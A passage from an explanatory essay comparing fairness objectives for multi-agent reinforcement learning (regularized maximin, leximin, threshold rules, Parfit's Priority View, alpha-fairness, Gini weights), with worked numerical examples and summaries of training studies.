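Here $R_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Adding the average restores strong Pareto, as the earlier example with a multiple of 0.01 showed, and makes the objective less sensitive to noise. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, A scores 0.072 more than C, so smaller errors in the minimum no longer change their ranking. If the faulty agent's returns have a standard deviation of 1, about 1,500 episodes of each policy would make that margin twice the standard error.

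Zhang and Shah compute the best policy as a game between two players, one choosing a policy and the other choosing which agent's return to count. The algorithm solves a small version of the game, then adds a policy or an agent if either player could do better with it. It finds the best new policy by maximizing a single score, a weighted sum of rewards, as in the method of Hartman and colleagues.

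They tested it on a factory that divides resources among work cells. With four cells and 20 resources, maximizing the sum gave the cells between 117 and 444 each, while the fair policy gave every cell about 251. The minimum more than doubled, and the total fell by only 3%. Every cell could make good use of extra resources, so this example does not test how the policy handles a cell that extra resources would barely help.

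The value of $\varepsilon$ decides that case. A change that raises the minimum by $g$ and lowers the total by $L$ improves the score when

$$g > \frac{\varepsilon}{n} L, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \frac{L}{g} < \frac{n}{\varepsilon}$$

With ten agents and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the group can lose up to 1,000 units for each unit that the minimum gains. The move from A to B loses the group 719 units, which is why the multiple of 0.01 in the earlier example selected B. With 100 agents and the same $\varepsilon$, the limit rises to 10,000. A designer can prevent such trades by choosing the acceptable ratio first and calculating $\varepsilon$ from it. Zhang and Shah define $\varepsilon$ as arbitrarily small, but they note that some applications may need a larger value to trade fairness against overall performance.

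Regularized maximin also lacks leximin's protection for the second-worst-off. Suppose the faulty agent is stuck at 1, and the other nine can have either 2 for one agent and 10 for each of the other eight, or 5 for one and 9.5 for each of the other eight. Leximin selects the second option, but regularized maximin selects the first because its total is higher by 1.

### Treating small differences as ties

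A designer can instead ignore differences in the lowest return that are smaller than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.15, A and B tie on the lowest return and A wins on the second-lowest. The same tolerance keeps small errors from affecting the comparison of A and C.

The tolerance can make the ranking inconsistent. With two agents and the same tolerance, returns of 1 and 10 rank above 1.1 and 6, because the minimums count as tied and 10 is more than 6. Returns of 1.1 and 6 rank above 1.2 and 2 for the same reason. But 1.2 and 2 rank above 1 and 10, because those minimums differ by 0.2, which exceeds the tolerance. A training algorithm that keeps whichever policy wins the latest comparison could cycle through these three outcomes forever.

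The algorithm can avoid the circle by keeping every option whose minimum is within 0.15 of the highest minimum, then choosing the one with the best second-lowest return. With all three options available, it keeps (1.1, 6) and (1.2, 2) and selects (1.1, 6). If (1.2, 2) becomes unavailable, it selects (1, 10) instead, even though (1.1, 6) is still available. This violates contraction consistency, the assumption that Tungodden and Vallentyne questioned.

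In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues train a single agent on several rewards in a fixed order of importance, such as safety before speed. One of their algorithms keeps the actions whose estimated value for the first reward is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best, then narrows these down by the second reward, and so on. A version for leximin would have to change the order whenever a different agent became the worst-off.

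Skalse and colleagues' proof that the algorithm finds the best policy requires $\tau$ to be smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, which a designer generally can't know in advance. A stuck agent makes this requirement impossible to meet, because every action has the same value for that agent. For any $\tau$, they still prove that the eventual loss on the first reward is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With a $\tau$ of 0.01 and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, that limit is 1, which is the faulty agent's entire return in A.

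Another approach widens the group that gets priority. Many people read Rawls's difference principle as leximin, but Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, point out that Rawls gave priority to the total or average benefits of a group larger than the strictly worst-off. If this group is the lowest two agents, their average return is 5.5 in A and 1.55 in B, so A wins. But the problem would return if two agents were equally faulty. If the group is everyone below a return of 5, its average is 1 in A and 1.91 in B, so B wins, and the nine additional agents who have fallen into the group raise its average.

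### Switching to the sum

Hooker and Williams (2011), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, had health care in mind. They wanted to help the worst-off patients unless doing so took too much from everyone else. For two people, their rule follows maximin when the gap between them is at most $\Delta$ and the sum when it is larger. For $n$ agents, the score is

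$$W_\Delta = (n-1)\Delta + n R_{(1)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\ R_i - R_{(1)} - \Delta)$$

Agents within $\Delta$ of the lowest return count as if they had the lowest return. Gains to an agent further ahead count in full. If everyone except the worst-off agent is more than $\Delta$ ahead, the score equals the sum of returns.

With $\Delta$ at 5, A scores 91 and B scores 56. The rule selects A over B for any $\Delta$ below about 8.9, but it can still favor the worst-off agent when the sacrifice is more reasonable. For example, in outcome E the faulty agent has 5 and the others have 9 each. E's sum is 86, lower than A's 91, but E scores 95, so the rule selects E over A. The table compares the objectives on these choices.

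| Objective | A or C? | A or B? | A or E? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | A | A |
| Maximin | Tie | B | E |
| Leximin | A | B | E |
| Regularized maximin, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | A | B | E |
| Regularized maximin, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ | A | A | E |
| Leximin with a tolerance of 0.15 | A | A | E |
| Threshold rule, $\Delta = 5$ | A | A | E |

Hooker and Williams prefer their rule to a weighted combination of the sum and the minimum because they think any particular weight is hard to justify or interpret. Their parameter $\Delta$ has the same units as the returns, and people can choose it by looking at the choices it leads to in typical cases. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) agrees that this is potentially appealing and finds that nearly all the other methods it assesses lack a parameter that people can understand and apply. This objection to weights is less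 damaging to regularized maximin than it seems, since $n/\varepsilon$ is the largest loss the designer will accept for each unit of gain.

The threshold rule still permits waste among agents nearly as badly off as the worst-off agent. With $\Delta$ at 5 and the faulty agent at 1, it gives the same score whether the others have 5 or 2. *A Just Approach Balancing Rawlsian Leximax Fairness and Utilitarianism* combines the switch with a lexicographic rule instead of maximin, maximizing a different welfare function in each round.

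The switch also makes training by small improvements unreliable. At B, a small gain for the faulty agent counts ten times and a small gain for a capable agent counts for nothing, so training pushes the group towards equality. At A, both gains count once, so training pushes towards a higher sum. A group that starts near B may never reach A, although A scores higher. Hooker and Williams avoid this by giving the problem to an integer programming solver. The solver takes only seconds for a thousand groups of patients, but it needs a complete description of what is possible.

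The most serious drawback is that whoever is furthest behind can lose priority. At E, the faulty agent has priority because it is within 5 of the others. At A, it is 9 behind, so a gain for it counts no more than the same gain for anyone else. This may be the right way to treat a broken robot, but a patient would lose priority by becoming too ill.

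## Is extra weight for the worse-off a workable middle path?

The threshold rule stops giving an agent priority once it falls too far behind, while leximin keeps that priority however much the others lose. A third option gives gains more weight the lower an agent's return is, but keeps that weight finite, so a large enough loss to the others can always outweigh a small gain. Parfit offered a view of this kind to people persuaded by the leveling-down objection, and network engineers have a formula for it.

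### Nagel's two children

Parfit begins with an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines having two children, one healthy and happy and the other with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first child would flourish. Nagel supposes that the suburb would do substantially more for the first child than the city would do for the second. Parfit puts numbers on the choice:

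| | First child | Second child | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

Nagel calls moving to the city an egalitarian decision because it is more urgent to help the second child, who is handicapped. Parfit finds two separate ideas in this. The move would reduce the gap between the children from 16 to 10, which matters if inequality is bad. It would also help the child who is badly off, which might matter more than helping the other child even if nobody cared about the gap. Parfit suspects that Nagel would think it just as urgent to help the handicapped child if that child had no healthy sibling, in which case Nagel's reason has nothing to do with equality.

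Parfit calls the second idea the Priority View and defines it as the claim that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Utilitarians also often help the badly off first, because the badly off are usually easier to help. The Priority View gives them extra weight even when they are harder to help. Parfit says this priority is not absolute, since great enough benefits to better-off people can outweigh it. Maximin and leximin, however, would choose the city even if the suburb raised the first child to 1,000.

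In Parfit's analogy, people at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, a benefit to someone at level 10 matters more because 10 is a low level, whether or not anyone else is at 20. Bringing the better-off down to 10 therefore improves nothing. The view can still favour equal outcomes. In his example of the two populations separated by the Atlantic, a prioritarian can prefer everyone at 145 to half at 100 and half at 200, because the gains of 45 go to people who are worse off than those who lose 55.

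Parfit's numbers measure benefits, but an agent's return may not. If returns count parcels, and a customer's tenth parcel is less useful than the first, a designer has a utilitarian reason to give more weight to low returns. A designer who also holds the Priority View would need to add further weight.

### One number for the strength of priority

Alpha-fairness was first used to divide bandwidth among the users of a network. It applies the same function to every agent's return and adds up the results:

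$$W_\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_\alpha(R_i), \qquad U_\alpha(R) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{R^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \text{if } \alpha \ne 1 \\[2mm] \ln R & \text{if } \alpha = 1 \end{cases}$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, this is the sum of the returns. When $\alpha$ is 1, it is the sum of their logarithms, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the product of the returns. This is proportional fairness. As $\alpha$ grows, the lowest return increasingly decides the ranking. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* describes the limit as maximin, while *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes it as leximin. Both descriptions are reasonable because the lowest return dominates, but the other returns still affect the ranking at any finite $\alpha$, so a very high $\alpha$ breaks ties the way leximin does.

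As long as returns are positive, $U_\alpha$ rises with the return at every finite $\alpha$, so the objective satisfies strong Pareto and always ranks A above C and D. Whether it ranks A above B depends on how much weight it gives to a gain for the faulty agent.

The slope of $U_\alpha$ gives that exchange rate. At a return of $R$, the slope is $R^{-\alpha}$, so a small gain to agent $i$ counts

$$\left(\frac{R_j}{R_i}\right)^{\alpha}$$

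times as much as an equal small gain to agent $j$. If one agent has twice the return of another, a gain to the poorer one counts twice as much when $\alpha$ is 1 and four times as much when $\alpha$ is 2.

For Nagel's children, when $\alpha$ is 1, the product is 200 for the city and 225 for the suburb, so the suburb ranks higher. When $\alpha$ is 2, the city scores −0.150 and the suburb −0.151, so the city ranks slightly higher. The ranking switches at an $\alpha$ of about 1.88. The table also includes outcome E, in which the faulty agent has 5 and the nine others have 9 each.

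| $\alpha$ | Weight on a small gain to the faulty agent in A, relative to a capable one | City or suburb? | A or E? | A or B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Suburb | A | A |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | Suburb | A | A |
| 1 | 10 | Suburb | E | A |
| 2 | 100 | City | E | A |
| 5 | 100,000 | City | E | A |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | City | E | B |

A designer can use any $\alpha$ between about 0.62 and 5.65 to accept the reasonable sacrifice in E and reject the extreme one in B. The range is wide, so $\alpha$ doesn't need to be chosen precisely. The worst-case loss is also lower near the bottom of the range, since the limit on the loss is lower for proportional fairness than for maximin when all agents have the same maximum.

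B still scores worse when $\alpha$ is 3, even though a small gain to the faulty agent already counts 1,000 times as much as a small gain to one of the capable agents, who lose 720 units in total for each unit the faulty agent gains. This is because the weight on the capable agents' returns rises as they lose. By the time they are down to 2, they are not much better off than the faulty agent, so losing the last few units lowers the objective much more than losing the first few.

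### Stopping part of the way

If the group can stop between A and B, a moderate $\alpha$ may choose a compromise. Suppose again that each capable agent can give up $x$ and that the faulty agent then gains $kx$. Provided it is worth giving up anything, the best $x$ satisfies

$$\frac{10 - x}{1 + kx} = \left(\frac{9}{k}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The table gives the results for a $k$ of 0.0125, the rate in the move from A to B.

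| $\alpha$ | Each capable agent | Faulty agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 91 |
| 3 | 9.07 | 1.01 | 82.6 |
| 4 | 5.47 | 1.06 | 50.3 |
| 6 | 3.25 | 1.08 | 30.3 |
| 10 | 2.12 | 1.10 | 20.2 |
| Maximin | 1.11 | 1.11 | 11.1 |

Alpha-fairness is a middle path only if $\alpha$ is moderate. The capable agents start to give up return at an $\alpha$ of about 2.86, well before the objective would rank B above A. At an $\alpha$ of 4, each gives up almost half its return so that the faulty agent can gain 0.06.

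Extra weight for the worse-off removes the sudden jump that maximin makes when an agent goes from barely improvable to not improvable at all. With alpha-fairness, the others give up nothing once $k$ is below $9/10^\alpha$, which is 0.09 for an $\alpha$ of 2 and 0.009 for an $\alpha$ of 3. At either value of $\alpha$, they give up nothing whether $k$ is 0.001 or 0, so a designer doesn't need to find out which it is.

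A moderate $\alpha$ also makes the ranking less sensitive to noise. When $\alpha$ is 2, A scores 3.6 more than C. The faulty agent contributes −1 to each score and can never contribute more than 0, so overestimating its return in C could raise C's score by at most 1, which is too little to reverse the ranking. When $\alpha$ is 20, A's lead is less than a millionth, and an error of a millionth in the faulty agent's return can reverse the ranking.

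### Weights that depend on rank

The generalized Gini function also gives extra weight to the worse-off, but it assigns the weights by rank:

$$W_{\text{Gini}} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k R_{(k)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0$$

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* lists three properties of this function. It satisfies strong Pareto, it ignores which agent has which return, and its score rises when a better-off agent transfers part of its lead to a worse-off one without loss. Alpha-fairness also has all three when $\alpha$ is above 0 and returns are positive, so neither function favours leveling down.

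Suppose the lowest rank has weight $w$ and the other nine share the remaining $1 - w$ equally. (Equal weights on the rest depart slightly from the strict ordering above.) A then scores $10 - 9w$ and B scores $2 - 0.9w$, so B scores higher only if $w$ exceeds about 0.988. At that point, the lowest return counts 720 times as much as each of the others. If the weights instead halve from one rank to the next, starting at 1/2 for the lowest, A scores 5.49 and B scores 1.55.

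These weights stay the same as the gap between agents narrows, as long as the ranks don't change. So even if the group can stop between A and B, the function favors either no sacrifice or continuing until all ten returns are equal, unless the two sides balance exactly. It doesn't produce compromises like those in the table.

A bigger difference from the Priority View is that an agent's weight depends on how the others are doing. An agent with a return of 5 has the highest weight if everyone else has more and the lowest if everyone else has less. This means an agent whose return is stuck can affect a choice that only changes the returns of others. Suppose two agents can have returns of 2 and 8 or returns of 3 and 5, and the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, from the lowest return to the highest. If a third agent is stuck at 0, the first option has the higher weighted total, 1.5 against 1.375.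 If the third agent is stuck at 4, the second option does, 3.125 against 3.

| Return of the stuck agent | Score with 2 and 8 | Score with 3 and 5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.375 | 2 and 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.125 | 3 and 5 |

The third agent gains and loses nothing in either row, but its level changes what the other two should get. In Parfit's analogy, this would be like finding it harder to breathe because somebody else had moved downhill. Egalitarians may not mind, since they think comparisons between people matter. Under alpha-fairness, a stuck agent with a positive return adds the same amount to both scores, so it cannot affect the choice.

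### Zero and negative returns

The main practical weakness of alpha-fairness is that it needs positive returns. As a return approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and so does $U_\alpha$ for any $\alpha$ above 1. If one agent is stuck at 0, every outcome scores minus infinity, no matter how well the other agents do. Using the product of the returns doesn't help, because the product is 0 in every outcome, so training has nothing to improve. With an $\alpha$ below 1, the stuck agent contributes 0 and the other returns still count. Negative returns are still a problem, though. For example, $\alpha = 1/2$ requires the square root of each return, and a negative number has no real square root.

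Some of the games discussed earlier, including Gallego's version of Cleanup, can produce negative returns. Two of the test problems in the 2021 study of decentralized agents, traffic lights and a data centre, also had negative rewards. The study could not apply alpha-fairness to them directly, so it used the generalized Gini function, which accepts any returns.

The usual fix is to add a constant to every return. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* adds a constant $\nu$, set to 0.1 in its experiments, to each agent's expected return. The exchange rate then becomes

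$$\left(\frac{R_j + \nu}{R_i + \nu}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The choice of $\nu$ therefore affects how much priority the worse-off agent gets. If one agent has 0 and another has 10, a small gain to the first counts 101 times as much when $\alpha$ is 1 and $\nu$ is 0.1, but only 11 times as much when $\nu$ is 1. Adding a large constant to the returns can remove most of the priority without any change in $\alpha$. If a designer added 1,000 to returns of −200 and 500, they would become 800 and 1,500, and the worse-off agent's gains would count less than twice as much as the other's.

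If the designer knows that an agent is stuck at 0, a better solution is to leave it out of the sum. Nothing can change its return, so this cannot harm it, and the objective can then compare outcomes for the rest. But an agent that hasn't learned to score yet looks the same in the data, and if it were left out, the objective would give no incentive to help it.

The designer also has to choose $\alpha$. One way is to ask how many units an agent with 10 should give up so that an agent with 1 can gain one unit, when both changes are small. An answer of 30 implies an $\alpha$ of about 1.48, since $10^{1.48}$ is about 30. The designer can then check whether the same $\alpha$ gives acceptable answers elsewhere. For example, it implies that an agent with twice another's return should give up about 2.8 units so that the other can gain one. If that seems too high or too low, no single $\alpha$ matches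 the designer's views. Training requires a precise $\alpha$, but Parfit accepted that there may be no precise answer about how great a benefit has to be to outweigh priority. He thought the answer would still be clear in many cases.

### Does the objection apply to priority too?

Parfit claims that the Priority View avoids the leveling-down objection because it does not treat inequality as bad in itself. The philosopher Ingmar Persson disputes this in *Why Levelling Down Could Be Worse for Prioritarianism than for Egalitarianism* (2008). He argues that if benefits have more value at lower levels, bringing the better-off down removes the least valuable units of benefit and raises the average value of the rest.

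For example, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 ranks outcomes for the ten agents by the sum of the square roots of their returns. In A, the agents have 91 units with a total value of 29.5, or 0.32 per unit. In D, they have 9 units with a total value of 9.5, or 1.05 per unit. On Persson's argument, prioritarians must admit that D is better than A in one respect.

Thomas Porter (2011) replied in *Prioritarianism and the Levelling Down Objection* that a sensible prioritarian cares about the total value of the benefits and can be indifferent to the average value per unit. That seems right, because the Priority View doesn't include valuing a high average for its own sake, in the way that telic egalitarians value equality. The total, which prioritarians aim to increase, falls by about two thirds between A and D.

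A related challenge is that the objective can be written in a form that appears to reward equality. With an $\alpha$ of 1, ranking outcomes by the sum of the logarithms is the same as ranking them by the geometric mean, which equals the ordinary mean multiplied by a factor that falls as returns become more unequal. The mean is 9.1 and the factor is 0.87 in A, while the mean is 1.9 and the factor is 0.98 in C, so moving from A to C improves one part of the formula. But the same ranking can be written as a sum in which each agent's contribution depends only on its own return. As with the inequality penalty for two agents, the algebra doesn't show which reason a designer has for using the formula.

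The philosopher Michael Weber has asked how prioritarians must specify their view to avoid the objection. The answer also matters in engineering, because a designer could easily mistake "more weight for the worse-off" to mean multiplying each agent's whole return by a weight that depends on its final level. With a weight of $1/R^2$, an agent with a return of $R$ contributes $R \times 1/R^2$, or $1/R$. A then scores 1.9 and D scores 11.1, so the objective favours D, where every agent is worse off.

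The weight should apply to each additional unit at the level where it is gained. Summing the weighted units gives the alpha-fair formula, which for an $\alpha$ of 2 is $-1/R$. The scores become −1.9 and −11.1, and A wins. The only difference is the sign, which comes from dividing by $1 - \alpha$, a constant that a programmer might leave out because it looks unimportant. A correctly specified priority weight can make a gain to a well-off agent count for arbitrarily little, but it can never make that gain count as a loss.

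Michael Huemer (2012), in *Against Equality and Priority*, argues that we should reject both views. He relies on three assumptions:

1. If one outcome is better than another for everyone who exists in either, it is better.
2. If one outcome has a higher total, a higher average and no more inequality, it is better.
3. If a first outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

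To illustrate the argument, suppose that in outcome A, Ann has 100 and Bob has 1. In outcome B, Ann has 99.5 and Bob never exists. In outcome C, both have 49.5. A is better than B for Ann, and also for Bob if a life at level 1 is better for him than no life at all, so A is better than B by the first assumption. B has a higher total than C (99.5 against 99), a higher average, and no inequality, so B is better than C by the second assumption. It follows that A is better than C. Almost any prioritarian would say the opposite, since Bob's gain of 48.5 in moving from A to C starts from a very low level and Ann's loss is only slightly larger.

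A prioritarian can reply that existing cannot be better for Bob than never existing, because if he never existed there would be nobody for whom that was worse. Another reply is to reject the second assumption. On the square-root version of the Priority View, two people at 49.5 have a combined score of 14.1, while Ann alone at 99.5 has 10.0. The drawback of this second reply is that it also ranks eleven people at level 1 above one person at 100. Adding up well-being without extra weight would require more than a hundred people at level 1 to give that ranking.

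A designer with a fixed group of agents never has to compare groups of different sizes, so weighting returns will not lead to a contradiction in practice. This does not refute Huemer, whose conclusion is about two outcomes that contain the same two people, but it does mean the designer can reject one of his assumptions without deciding which. If the designer also chooses the size of the group, alpha-fairness has to be modified. For any $\alpha$ above 1, every agent contributes a negative amount to the score, so adding an agent always lowers it, however well that agent does and even if nobody else is affected.

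Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that giving priority to the worse-off mishandles risks to a single person. This objection is separate from all of these and applies whenever the designer weights each episode's returns before averaging.

### What training has shown

Priority weighting has an advantage over maximin in training because it learns from every agent's results. A policy gradient for alpha-fairness estimates how much better or worse than expected an action turned out for each agent, divides that estimate by the agent's expected return raised to the power $\alpha$, and sums the weighted estimates across agents. With an $\alpha$ of 1, a capable agent's results in A count a tenth as much as the faulty agent's, whereas a gradient based on the minimum ignores the capable agent's results.

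*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reported an early test in 2021. Each agent had two policies. The first learned to increase the agent's own return. The second learned to increase the group's welfare score, using the first policy's recommended actions and information about how well neighbouring agents were doing. Agents used only the self-interested policy at the start of training, then used it less and less until they stopped halfway through. The idea was that an agent has to know how to collect reward before it can usefully share.

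The study tested an $\alpha$ of 0.9 and Gini weights that halved with each rank, and based its results on the last 50 episodes of five training runs. In the ghost game, one of the tests, the two-part design achieved a higher total and a more even split among the agents than a single policy trained directly on either welfare function. Performance dropped when the researchers gave the second policy advice from an untrained first policy, so the improvement came from what the self-interested policy had learned and not just from the larger network.

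Its traffic test is closer to the case of an agent that is hard to help. Nine agents each controlled the lights at one crossing in a three-by-three grid, and some crossings naturally had more traffic than others. Training on the Gini function produced the lowest waiting times of the methods tested. The method built on the fair-efficient reward had more even waiting times than lights that changed at random, but the highest total waiting time of all. That looks like leveling down, but the method's training also diverged, so the result may reflect a failure to learn.

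Xu and colleagues compared proportional fairness with the sum of returns in February 2026, using a version of Cleanup in which agents are rewarded for apples and not penalized for cleaning. Seven agents, each with its own neural networks and a limited view of the map, played episodes of 100 steps. Agents trained on the sum collected about 40 apples per episode. Only two of the seven learned to harvest, while the others cleaned the river or did nothing. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount, was close to 0.8. Agents trained on proportional fairness collected about 120 apples per episode and shared them fairly evenly, at about 17 each.

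The sum also ranks 120 apples above 40, so this is another failure of learning. Xu and colleagues explain that when every agent is rewarded for the group's total, its reward often has little to do with its own actions. An agent that does nothing useful gets the same credit as one that harvests. Proportional fairness divides each agent's signal by its expected return, which reduces successful agents' influence on the others and encourages further exploration when returns are uneven.

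They also varied how much weight each agent gave to the rest of the group. (They call this setting alpha, but it measures altruism and is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in alpha-fairness.) Each agent maximized the logarithm of its own return plus a multiple of the others' logarithms. A multiple of 0.7 produced the most apples. A multiple of 1, which gives all agents the same objective, produced the fewest apples and the least equality. A multiple of 0.2 also produced fewer apples than 0.7, because agents had less reason to clean. An agent may therefore learn better if it gives its own return more weight than the designer's objective does.

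For simple two-player games, Xu and colleagues calculated how much altruism it takes to make cooperation stable. Suppose both players get 3 if they cooperate, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. With logarithms, neither player gains by defecting once the multiple reaches

$$\frac{\ln 4 - \ln 3}{\ln 3 - \ln 1} \approx 0.26$$

Without logarithms, the same calculation gives $(4-3)/(3-1)$, or 0.5. Players need less concern for each other with logarithms because the logarithm gives more weight to the cooperator's drop from 3 to 1 than to the defector's rise from 3 to 4.

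Four months later, the same researchers tested alpha-fairness with values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*. Agents update their policies one at a time in a random order, each taking account of the changes made before it, and the method limits how much a policy can change in one update. For an idealized version of the algorithm, they prove that the group's score never falls and that any policies the algorithm settles on are an equilibrium, where no agent could raise the score by changing only its own policy. The group could still be stuck at a poor outcome if escaping it required two agents to change their policies together.

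In Harvest, their methods collected slightly more apples than the same algorithms trained on the sum, and the apples were more evenly shared. In Cleanup, the gain in apples was minimal, and the proportional-fairness method from February seemed to do better than the new ones. Higher values of $\alpha$ generally led to more equal results, but at 1.5, the number of apples dropped sharply during training in Cleanup for one of the two new algorithms.

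The researchers found that performance often deteriorated when $\alpha$ was above 1. The weights on successful agents become very small, so learning depends heavily on the agents doing worst. If those agents explore badly or get stuck on a poor policy, the updates become erratic. Smaller updates help to some extent. The other algorithm coped better at $\alpha = 1.5$ in Cleanup, with a limit on policy change one-tenth of the one the researchers used at lower values.

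A stuck agent could make this worse. Its actions have no effect on its return, so its average contribution to the gradient should be zero, but the estimates would still contain noise. In A, an $\alpha$ of 1.5 would weight that noise 32 times as heavily as the noise in a capable agent's estimates. At an $\alpha$ of 5.65, where the objective begins to rank B above A, the ratio would be about 450,000. Current methods therefore have trouble in training at values of $\alpha$ well below those at which the objective would sacrifice the nine capable agents for a gain of 0.1.

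It is still unclear whether the worst-off agent does better under priority weighting than under maximin training, because none of the three studies included a group trained on the minimum in its main comparisons. The best evidence is indirect and comes from the ghost game. In the 2019 experiments, the worst-off agent did much better under the full fair-efficient method than under training on the minimum. In the 2021 study, which ran the fair-efficient method again, alpha-fair agents could beat it on both the total and the worst-off agent's result. This suggests that the worst-off agent would do far better under an $\alpha$ of 0.9 than under maximin training in that game, although the two studies used different training setups. For Cleanup, the closest maximin result is from Gallego's searches, but these used written programs and charged agents for cleaning, so the result cannot be compared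 with those for neural networks.
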